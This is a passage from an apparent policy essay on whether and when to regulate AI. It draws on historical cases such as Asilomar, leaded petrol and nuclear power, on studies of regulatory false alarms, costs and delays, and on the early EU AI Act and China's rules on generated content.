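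The precautions delayed research and required extra equipment, and some scientists resented them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the search for a cure for cancer. If scientists believed in that mission, he said, "it behooves us to accept some risk". But few people outside the laboratories had anything to lose from the precautions. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical application yet, so there was no industry to resist them.

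The rules were also unusually easy to change. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. The NIH guidelines were conditions on research funding, and the agency could revise them without a vote in Congress. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none. If it had passed one, scientists would probably have waited much longer for the rules to be relaxed.

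The case supports early rules if they are narrow and temporary and the body enforcing them can loosen them quickly. It is less useful for judging how to handle a danger decades away. The biologists were worried about specific experiments they could have done the following month. A similar pause on transformative AI today would have nothing as specific to forbid.

Parson doubts whether the case was a success. He suggests the experts knew so little that their risk assessment may have been closer to a ritual, after which they took a dangerous step and were lucky. This seems too pessimistic about the later years, when scientists had learned from experiments under containment, but it fairly describes how little anyone knew in 1975.

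### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. Parson puts it in the same class as AI, and it also raised fears of a distant catastrophe. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world. Nobody had built such a machine, and many chemists thought it was impossible.

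The American government funded research on the social effects of nanotechnology early. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. Three years later Congress passed a law requiring the programme to consider ethical and social concerns, explicitly listing artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity among them. In 2005 the National Science Foundation set up centres for the study of nanotechnology in society at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The centres cost roughly $11 million over their first five years, very little compared with the funding for the technology itself.

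The self-copying machines have not appeared. The more immediate worry was that some of the new particles might be poisonous, and in 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes affected the abdominal lining of mice much as asbestos does. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring companies to file a one-time report on the nanoscale materials they made. Most of this work came from ordinary toxicologists and from regulators using an existing chemicals law. It is hard to find a product or rule that the university centres changed.

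The centres did train people, and they helped develop the policy approach called responsible innovation. Genus and Stirling give American nanotechnology policy as an example of a government adopting that language. They warn that such programmes can end up focusing on how to carry out an existing plan instead of which technologies to pursue. This case also gives some support to Nordmann's complaint that speculative nanotechnology ethics drew attention away from existing problems.

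The policy was easy to undo because the grants ran out in about 2016. It was a cheap precaution against a distant harm, did little damage and could be stopped at any time, which gives limited support to the case for building capacity early. But the money funded scholarship more than regulatory capacity. The scholars had no power to demand information from companies, and regulators did not have to respond to their findings. Much of what the government had paid for disappeared when the grants ended, and an AI office meant to last thirty years could face the same risk.

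### The Audio Home Recording Act

American record companies had disliked home taping since the cassette became popular in the late 1960s, but in the 1980s they failed to persuade Congress to tax recorders and blank tapes. Each copy of a cassette sounded worse than the last, which limited the damage. In 1987 Sony introduced Digital Audio Tape, which made perfect copies. According to Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026), the industry came to see home recording as a threat to its existence.

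Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Manufacturers of digital recorders had to include a lock that allowed copies of an original but not copies of copies. They also had to pay 2% of each machine's price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, into a fund for musicians, record companies and music publishers. In return, people could not be sued for making copies for their own use.

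The Act applied only to machines whose main purpose was recording music. In 1993 a standards body approved the MP3 format, which made music files small enough to send over the early internet, and people were soon copying music on ordinary computers. Record companies tried to apply the Act to the Rio, a portable MP3 player, but a federal appeals court held in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999) that it covered neither computers nor the Rio. Users could in effect get around the Act by passing a recording through a computer, and O'Scannlain wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

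Congress knew about computers, which later made the Act obsolete, and chose to leave them out. O'Scannlain quotes a 1992 Senate report which recognised that computers could record music and said that a typical one would be exempt. Winter and Bullock treat the Act as a failed attempt to anticipate technology, and Authors Alliance says that Congress did not do its homework, but lawmakers' mistake was to misjudge how important the exception would become.

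The Act did little for the people it was supposed to help. Record companies and music publishers were entitled to more than half of the fund. Authors Alliance says the fund held over $5 million in 2000 and had paid everything out by 2015. Blank discs for stand-alone music recorders cost far more than physically identical discs for computers, so people bought the computer discs. In March 2017 the Copyright Royalty Board (2017) announced that the previous year's payments would not cover the cost of managing them. Congress has never repealed the Act, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *DART* page still sets out the forms manufacturers must file.

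Of the six cases, this one gives the clearest support for waiting, at least before writing rules that define a technology by its current form. It took seven years for a court to confirm that the Act had missed its target, and a rule written now for AI thirty years away would have to last much longer. The Act failed because it governed a product that hardly anyone bought, but for the same reason the mistake did little harm. An AI rule that companies could not avoid so easily might do more good, but it would also do more harm if it were wrong.

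### Nuclear power

Governments gained nuclear expertise by building the bomb, before there was a nuclear industry. The American government already controlled the technology when the country's first full-scale commercial nuclear power station began operating in 1957. In 1974 Congress split the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Engineers understood what radiation does to the body but could not calculate how likely a reactor was to fail, since a serious accident can result from a combination of many small faults.

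Regulators and operators dealt with this by giving each reactor layers of protection, with backup equipment, strict procedures and trained staff, so that one failure would not lead to a disaster. Parson regards the outcome as a remarkable success, and his figures for the three best-known accidents are lower than many people would guess.

| Accident | Deaths in Parson's account |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None expected from radiation |
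| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 35 soon afterwards and a projected 4,000 from cancer |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Close to none from radiation among the public, and about 50 from the evacuation |

Estimates of the death toll from Chernobyl vary widely. Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of old people, to the disruption that followed the disaster there. Even so, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. Parson calculates that if the United States had replaced its coal plants with Soviet reactors and suffered three Chernobyls a year, the switch would still have saved thousands of lives.

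His comparison can also count against the regulators. If strict rules made nuclear power too expensive, and utilities burned coal instead, the rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented. Winter and Bullock report this charge with some sympathy and say that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early as a result. That number is possible, since if coal would otherwise have killed 20,000 Americans a year, replacing a quarter of the country's coal generation with nuclear power for forty years would have prevented 200,000 deaths.

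American safety rules added cost and delay to nuclear reactors, especially when the rules changed during construction, but they can't account for the whole decline in American reactor construction. Utilities were cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, partly because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. France built most of its reactors in about fifteen years under a strong state programme, so close government control did not make construction impossible.

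Reversal has been slow. In 2024, decades after the complaints began, Congress passed a law to speed up reactor licensing. A country also cannot quickly recover the suppliers and skilled workers it lost when construction stopped. The early choice of the light water reactor has also lasted.

The history of nuclear power strongly supports building regulatory capacity early, since regulators who understood the technology were there from the start. The evidence on strict early rules is mixed. They probably helped prevent accidents, but a regulator whose job is to prevent accidents isn't blamed for deaths from coal burned in place of nuclear power, so it may ignore them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it counted the harm from models it approved but ignored the medicines or safety research delayed by a refusal.

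### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The makers suspended sales. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference, where public health experts warned that exhaust would slowly poison people in the streets.

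A government committee then spent a few months examining drivers and garage workers. It reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban but that the question needed more study, and sales resumed. For most of the next forty years, the leading authority on the lead additive's safety was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and used it. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health officials now treat 3.5 micrograms per decilitre as a sign of unusual exposure in a child.

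In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The EPA began to reduce lead in petrol in 1973. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, helped a good deal because lead ruins them, so new cars from 1975 needed unleaded fuel. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The US ban on leaded petrol for ordinary cars took full effect in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

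Removing lead from gasoline was affordable once governments tried, because refineries could change their methods and drivers could replace their cars gradually. But nobody could undo the damage to people who had been exposed as children. An early ban would have been right, and engineers already knew of other ways to prevent engine knock, including adding alcohol to the fuel.

Leaded petrol does not fit the Collingridge dilemma very well. Governments had a plausible warning within two years of the first sale, when the industry was still small enough to stop, but they had no source of evidence independent of the industry. Of the six cases, lead therefore gives the strongest support for building capacity early. A modest public laboratory, working from 1926 with the power to collect its own samples, might have made Patterson's findings decades earlier. It might also have deferred to Kehoe, as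 many officials did, so its independence would have mattered as much as its budget.

### Climate change

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, which he expected to take a very long time. In 1965 scientific advisers warned President Johnson that burning fossil fuels could change the climate, and in 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that a doubling would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992, most rich countries accepted emissions targets at Kyoto in 1997, and nearly every country made a pledge in Paris in 2015.

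Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew from about 11 billion tonnes in 1965 to more than 37 billion in 2024. In that time the world built most of the power stations, suburbs and steelworks that now make cuts expensive. The warming is also irreversible within the lifetimes of people now living, unless somebody finds an affordable way to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale.

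Parson leaves climate change off his list of newly discovered harms because it reached the political agenda two or three decades after scientists confirmed that the effect could be large. Smog and ozone loss, by contrast, became political issues soon after scientists explained them. He thinks opponents of controls invented most of the later "controversy" over climate change.

Of the six cases, this one is closest to the argument from long timelines, and it counts against the expectation that clear evidence will produce a timely response. Governments had decades of warning and, eventually, very good science. Knowledge improved, as the argument for waiting predicts, but control became harder over the same period, as Collingridge's account of entrenchment would suggest.

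The climate case also shows that research alone is of limited use. By 1990 governments had excellent climate research and an international panel to summarise it, but no laws that made emissions expensive. The case therefore favours early rules, preferably modest ones that tighten over time, such as a small carbon tax in the 1980s. A rule that automatically raised the tax as temperatures rose might have worked even better, if legislators had not interfered with it.

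Solar power and batteries have made emissions cuts far cheaper than they would have been in 1980, which advocates of waiting can cite in their favour. But much of the fall in price came from governments that subsidised solar panels while they were still expensive. Experts also misjudged solar power's growth. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency repeatedly expected it to level off or decline during a decade in which it grew by about 25% a year. A well-staffed AI office could also be wrong about what was coming.

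AI may be easier to regulate than fossil fuels in one respect. Almost everyone burned fossil fuels, so cutting their use meant asking whole populations to change. If only a few companies can build the most dangerous AI, governments will have fewer people to persuade, though those companies may be very powerful.

### What case histories cannot show

These six cases are famous, and cases usually become famous because something went badly wrong or people still argue about them. Early rules that worked without trouble get little attention, as do ignored warnings of harms that never happened. A writer can support very different conclusions by choosing different examples. Dickinson surveys technologies from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT and finds a repeated pattern of wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established companies and discourages experiment. Someone who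 started with lead, smog and the ozone layer would find a pattern of ignored warnings. To learn how common each pattern is, researchers have to count false alarms and missed dangers across many regulations, including obscure ones.

Only the nanotechnology and climate change cases began with worries about harm decades away. In the others, the danger was already present or could have arrived within a few years, so they are better evidence about how governments learn and change their minds than about how long governments should wait to regulate.

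Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy, but comparisons sometimes help. When the NIH relaxed its guidelines for some recombinant DNA experiments and no epidemic followed, scientists had good reason to think the original rules had been stricter than those experiments required. Countries removed lead from petrol in different years, so researchers could check whether lead levels in people's blood fell each time. Such comparisons work for harms that happen often or build up steadily, but they reveal much less about a catastrophe that may happen once.

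When a feared disaster never happens, either precautions prevented it or the danger was never real, and the absence of a disaster doesn't show which. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A technology with a 6% chance of causing a disaster each year would still have about a one in twenty chance of going fifty years without one. Case histories are further biased on the gravest risks, because nobody would be left to write about a technology that had destroyed humanity.

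An AI testing office will face the same difficulty. If it opens in 2027 and no catastrophe has happened by 2057, its supporters and critics can both claim they were right. The office could make the dispute easier to settle by publishing each year which dangerous abilities it found, how sure it was, and what developers changed as a result.

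## Counts of false alarms, costs and delays in regulation

Researchers have also counted false alarms, costs and delays across dozens or thousands of regulations, most of them American rules on pollution, medicines and workplaces. Counting reduces the influence of any one famous example, but researchers still have to decide which cases to include.

### How many rules were false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes about hazards that governments were slow to control. The first, in 2001, drew 12 lessons from 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In all 14, warnings existed and governments failed to act. The editors asked industry for examples of government precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

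Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged false alarms for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts in industry, universities and campaign groups.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm only if a regulator acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as action, but a decision to study the risk further did not. Under this definition, setting up an AI testing office could not count as a false alarm, even if the office proved pointless.

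| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
| The evidence is unsettled | About a third | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| No regulator acted, the critics overlooked other harms, or the remedy had risks of its own | Most of the rest | The MMR vaccine and autism, where no regulator acted |
| False alarm | 4 | Warning labels on saccharin |

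The other three false alarms led to an American programme to vaccinate everyone against swine flu, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation. Only the rules on saccharin and irradiation are much like what opponents of early AI regulation fear.

Four cases in 88 is less than 5%, but that figure doesn't measure the share of all regulations that were needless. Most of the 88 came from a handful of books by critics of regulation, and a needless rule that nobody complained about could not appear among them. The count also can't establish Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, because nobody drew a comparable sample of missed dangers. Most cases in the *Late lessons* volumes were included because governments had ignored a warning.

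The standard of proof also keeps the number of false alarms low. It is very hard to show that something is harmless, and the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put only one substance in its class "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A rule against a harmless chemical could so count as unsettled for decades. If every unsettled case were a false alarm, the share of false alarms would rise to nearly 40%. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also doubted many of the risks that the study counted as real. The study had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and he argued that such criteria could make even a non-existent risk look real.

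A less one-sided sample gives a higher figure. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 listed by an earlier researcher and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. He counted warnings rather than regulations, but the result roughly indicates how often a government would be right if it acted on every prominent alarm. That policy would be beneficial overall if acting on a true warning saved, on average, at least three-quarters of what acting on a false one wasted.

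Mazur found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners, and when they did not appear among many other alarms. The amount of publicity made no difference. His indicators conflict for AI, since there have been many warnings and they have come from scientists, campaigners and company leaders. The indicators are also based on only 31 cases, and Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides, probably the most influential of them, fitted neither pattern.

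### The swine flu vaccine

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died. Almost all the government's advisers favoured vaccinating the whole population before the next winter. According to Hansen and Tickner, one adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic.

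Officials rejected this proposal to build capacity and wait, because distributing the vaccine would take too long. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before a new strain caused massive outbreaks. President Ford committed $135 million to the vaccination programme, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

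With hindsight, the stockpile was the better choice, but the officials' objection was reasonable because they expected less warning than they would need to distribute it. Spending money on faster distribution would have made waiting safer. An AI office has a similar weakness if it can detect a danger in a week but needs two years to get a rule approved.

### What rules turned out to cost

Agencies usually publish a cost forecast for a major rule. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of the actual cost. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. This counts against the suspicion that agencies understate costs to get their rules through.

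Some rules cost less than expected because people found easier ways to comply. In a 1999 working paper on 25 rules, Harrington and colleagues mention an American limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle. Officials expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their methods and destroyed three. Other rules cost less because they achieved less than planned. Companies spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because they did not fully comply.

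The cost forecasts look less pessimistic when measured per unit of pollution removed. By that measure, the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace standards, underestimated costs about as often as they overestimated them.

Industry may also need time to find the cheaper methods. Harrington and colleagues point out that when companies' protests delay a rule that then costs less than they predicted, the delay may be part of the reason. This favours announcing a rule's requirements early and enforcing them later, as a conditional rule would. However, one vehicle inspection rule took effect years late and still cost more than forecast.

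The sample is small and uneven. It includes only rules that someone later studied, and economists seem to prefer studying taxes and tradable permits, for which agencies consistently overestimated unit costs. The study also left out indirect costs such as discouraged investment and slower innovation. The working paper cites economic models in which all American environmental regulation together costs society 30 to 50% more in the long run than companies spend on compliance. Critics of AI regulation worry most about the indirect costs.

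### The cost of waiting for a drug

The best-known attempts to measure the drawbacks of cautious regulation concern medicines. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs worked, as well as evidence that they were safe. It acted after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept the drug off the American market by insisting on better evidence.

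The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the law, and he blamed the law. Later researchers found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though the decline was smaller. The law was probably responsible for part of the American fall. A drug regulator can overlook patients who died because nobody developed the drug they needed, much as a nuclear regulator can overlook deaths from coal.

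In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines. Approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken at most about 56,000. But in the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards.

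Much of the earlier delay had protected nobody, because applications were waiting for someone to read them. A licensing system for AI with too few qualified staff would have the same problem. Even opponents of licensing might therefore support building regulatory capacity, since experienced staff would make any future licensing requirement less burdensome.

### How long rules take

The longest delays in these studies are in workplace safety. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. They took an average of 7 years and 9 months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years, measured from when OSHA first publicly indicated that it was working on each standard. More than half of the average time passed before OSHA published a proposal.

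OSHA is unusually slow. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it takes 50% longer than the EPA to issue a rule, which would put the EPA at about five years. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study by Jason and Susan Yackee of 14,495 rules that American agencies began between 1988 and 2006. Agencies finished most of them well within two years of proposing them. Rules that the White House budget office reviewed usually finished sooner than others, and review was associated with delay only for a minority of rules that were already stuck. Extra procedure may therefore explain less of the pacing problem than lawyers tend to assume.

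Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, answered a related study by the Yackees. He objected that timing a rule from its proposal leaves out most of the drafting, and that the many routine rules obscure the few controversial ones. He said the few studies that include drafting find that rules take six to eight years in total. The OSHA figures support his first point, and the second is relevant because a rule on frontier models would surely be controversial.

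Other counts differ for similar reasons. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, gives an average of 2.4 years for rules with large economic effects, rising to 3.8 years for those finished in the first part of 2016. The American Action Forum, a think tank more sceptical of regulation, objected that this left out rules agencies had issued with little or no notice. The omission may not change the typical figure much, since the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median of 401 days with such rules and 440 days without them.

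Those rushed rules show that governments can act fast in an emergency. During the pandemic, American agencies used expedited procedures for 55 major rules, according to a later GAO review, though these rules were less likely to include an estimate of their economic effects. OSHA can issue emergency standards, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too difficult to compile. It issued two in 2021, and the Supreme Court blocked one of them. An AI agency could probably issue a rule within months if it already had the legal power and the evidence, and if nobody disputed the danger. People might dispute a warning about a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

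### What makes an agency faster

Nine of the 58 OSHA standards had a timetable set by Congress or a court, and they took about 55 months on average, roughly half as long as the rest. Deadlines may not be the only reason, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures. The Yackees likewise found that deadlines and larger budgets were associated with faster rules.

A deadline may achieve little if the regulator has too few staff. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) reports that Congress ordered the American car-safety regulator, NHTSA, to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 it had issued six, all late. NHTSA then completed 37 final rules in three years, including some that Congress had not ordered, and attributed this partly to extra resources (NHTSA 2024). Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in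 January 2026, so it may slow down again.

Knowledge of the industry also helps regulators write rules. Officials at the American mine-safety agency told GAO that they write standards more easily because their inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, whereas OSHA has to arrange time-consuming site visits to learn about a hazard. Liu's *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* found that proposals were more likely to become final rules, with fewer delays, when the officials writing them had worked outside government. Experience inside government made no such difference. An AI office that tested models every month and had some staff from the industry should be able to draft a rule sooner than one that began its research after a warning.

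### A realistic lead time

Researchers have measured how long it takes to make rules much more often than how long it takes to build the agencies that write them. The US Department of Homeland Security began merging 22 agencies in 2003, and the Government Accountability Office still found weaknesses in its management ten years later, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Faulted for Program Fragmentation* (2013). That merger was far larger than any likely AI office. The British regulators that took over work from the European Union may be a closer comparison. The National Audit Office's *Regulating after EU Exit* found that they were still building their capability, even though they were established bodies working in familiar fields.

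OSHA started quickly. Congress gave it two years to adopt existing federal and industry standards without public comment. An AI agency could similarly adopt developers' own safety policies, if these were good enough.

An agency that must write its own binding rules might need between about six and a half and nearly thirteen years to put them in place. The lower estimate allows one year to pass a statute, one to hire staff and the 55 months OSHA takes to issue a standard with a deadline. The higher estimate allows three years for the statute, two for hiring and OSHA's overall average time to issue a standard. The six years assumed in the earlier worked example is therefore optimistic for binding rules, though probably too long for an office that only tests models.

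Some of these steps could overlap, and a government that already had the statute and the staff would save two to five years. It could save more if its staff had already done the research. Most of these figures come from the United States, where agencies draft rules expecting to be sued, so other countries may be faster.

### Whether anybody goes back to change a rule

Step-by-step regulation depends on governments revisiting their early rules, and OSHA mostly has not. Hundreds of its requirements are based on about 200 industry standards, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them, despite decades of new machinery. The law does not require OSHA to review them, and changing or revoking a standard takes the same procedure as creating one.

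Repeal can be quicker when politicians care enough. Congress struck down an OSHA rule on repetitive strain and similar injuries in 2001, within months of its publication. In July 2025, the EPA proposed repealing the finding that underlies its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. It planned to finish that September, but according to Capstone's *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump's Regulatory Ambition* (2026), the final version did not reach the White House for review until January 2026. The EPA still moved fast compared with OSHA.

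Requiring agencies to review their rules seems to help somewhat. EPA officials told GAO that the Clean Air Act's regular reviews had made it easier to set standards for certain air pollutants. But officials can meet such a requirement by concluding that a rule needs no change, and in a 2007 study of nine agencies, GAO found that reviews required by law usually ended that way. Reviews that agencies chose to do led to action more often.

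Expiry dates are harder to ignore. In 2015, when surveillance powers in the Patriot Act were about to lapse, Congress had to vote on them and ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An expiry date can also remove a rule that many people still want. The American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004 because its supporters could not get it renewed.

Reviewing laws before they expire also requires staff. In 2022 the British government proposed that thousands of laws inherited from the European Union should lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. Departments could not examine them all in time, and in May 2023 the government settled for a list of about 600 to revoke. These examples don't show how often expiry dates lead to better rules. An expiry date on an early AI rule would at least force a decision about whether to keep it, but the decision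 would be poor if nobody had studied how the rule was working.

### From chemicals and workplaces to AI

The false-alarm counts apply least well to AI. They cover limited harms that scientists could study afterwards, so they are no better a guide to a one-off catastrophe than the case histories. Hansen and Tickner themselves found few parallels between their four cases.

In their study of regulatory costs, Harrington and colleagues could set aside a rule's effects on the wider economy because most of the rules they studied applied to a single industry. A rule that slowed AI in general would affect hospitals, banks and laboratories as well as the companies that build the models, and a count of compliance costs would leave out most of those effects. A narrow duty, such as publishing a safety policy, is more like the rules in the study.

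The figures on delay probably transfer best to AI, because they depend mainly on legislatures, courts and staffing. But a slow rule does more harm in a field that changes quickly. OSHA began work on silica dust in 1997 and finished its standard in 2016, when silica was as dangerous as it had been in 1997. If an AI rule took OSHA's average time and came out in December 2026, work on it would have begun in early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Over thirty years a government could make three or four such attempts, but each rule might be out of date by the time it was finished.

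## What the first AI laws and agencies show

Governments have been writing AI law long enough to check some of these predictions against AI itself. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. China, California and New York followed with narrower rules, and several governments opened offices to test models. Five years of AI law can't show how an institution would hold up over thirty, but they can show how soon an early rule goes wrong and how hard it is to correct.

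### The EU AI Act

The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act classified AI systems by their use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams. It put few or no duties on most other systems. The draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, which had no obvious place in the scheme because a company may sell the same model for writing code, answering legal questions and planning holidays.

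National governments in the EU began drafting clauses on general-purpose systems for the AI Act in late 2021, and after ChatGPT's release these became one of the main disputes in the negotiations. The final text, published in July 2024, gave general-purpose models their own chapter, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks from cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Of these risks, loss of control is closest to the distant dangers debated in the argument over long timelines.

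A Code of Practice explains what the duties involve. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, and the Commission published it in July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties began. Developers can sign it or show in another way that they comply with the duties. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta refused to sign. Signatories with the most advanced models write a safety framework and then a report on how each model follows it. They also promise to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

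The older part of the Act has gone much worse. Companies can most easily meet the high-risk duties by following official technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still being developed.

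In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. It postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules. It also banned AI tools that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, notes that it rolled back nothing already in force.

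If nobody moves the dates again, the whole Act will be in effect seven years and three months after the Commission proposed it, which is only slightly less time than the average American workplace safety standard takes. Legislators added the general-purpose chapter last, but it took effect more than two years before the high-risk duties will. A small group of experts could finish a code in ten months, while the standards bodies, which need agreement across many countries and companies, took more than three years to produce one document.

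The early start still had some value. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU had a bill halfway through its legislature and could add a chapter to it. A new bill in 2023 would probably have taken longer to pass, although one that dealt only with general-purpose models might have been simpler.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus delayed them while making mostly cosmetic changes. She is right that a postponement leaves the requirements much as they were. Companies still have to prepare for them, though most of the technical details are unpublished. It is difficult to judge whether the requirements are excessive, because no company has yet had to meet them.

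### What the EU can change without a new law

The Omnibus was necessary because legislators had written the starting dates into the Act itself. Some other parts are easier to change because the Commission can alter them by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months.

| Part of the Act | How the EU can change it |
|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses | Delegated act |
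| Computing threshold for the most advanced models | Delegated act |
| Documents that model developers must keep | Delegated act |
| Code of Practice | Revision by the Commission's AI Office, with experts and companies |
| Banned uses | New law |
| Starting dates | New law |
| Exemption for research and testing | New law |

Winter and Bullock point to another fixed element, the choice to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has created a new one, with all the duties that follow. In July 2025 the Commission partly answered this in guidelines that treat another company's modification as a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines were quick to write, but they do not bind the courts.

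The drafters made most of the numbers and lists adjustable, but their basic assumption, that the danger comes from a finished product a company places on the market, is much harder to change.

### China's rules on generated content

On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, China's internet regulator published rules on "deep synthesis", its term for content that AI generates or alters. Providers had to label such content and tell users about it. The regulator adopted a second set, on "generative AI", in May 2023, which took effect that August. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, presents the first set as a striking example of how quickly AI rules become obsolete.

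The first rules were less obsolete than this suggests, because their definition included software that answers questions in text and so already covered services like ChatGPT. The 2023 rules also kept the earlier labelling requirements for images and video. The regulator had not foreseen how many people would use these tools or for how many purposes, so it added duties on training data and on what the systems produce, and it issued more detailed labelling rules that took effect in September 2025.

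The revision was fast partly because the regulator did not need a vote in a legislature. It published a draft in April 2023, took comments and softened it. For example, the draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version asked providers to take effective steps to make it more accurate. Few people outside the government could have blocked the rules, which also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A democracy would not want to copy that part of the process, but it could copy the decision to start with a narrow labelling duty, which remained useful after the technology changed.

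### SB 1047 and the cost of DeepSeek

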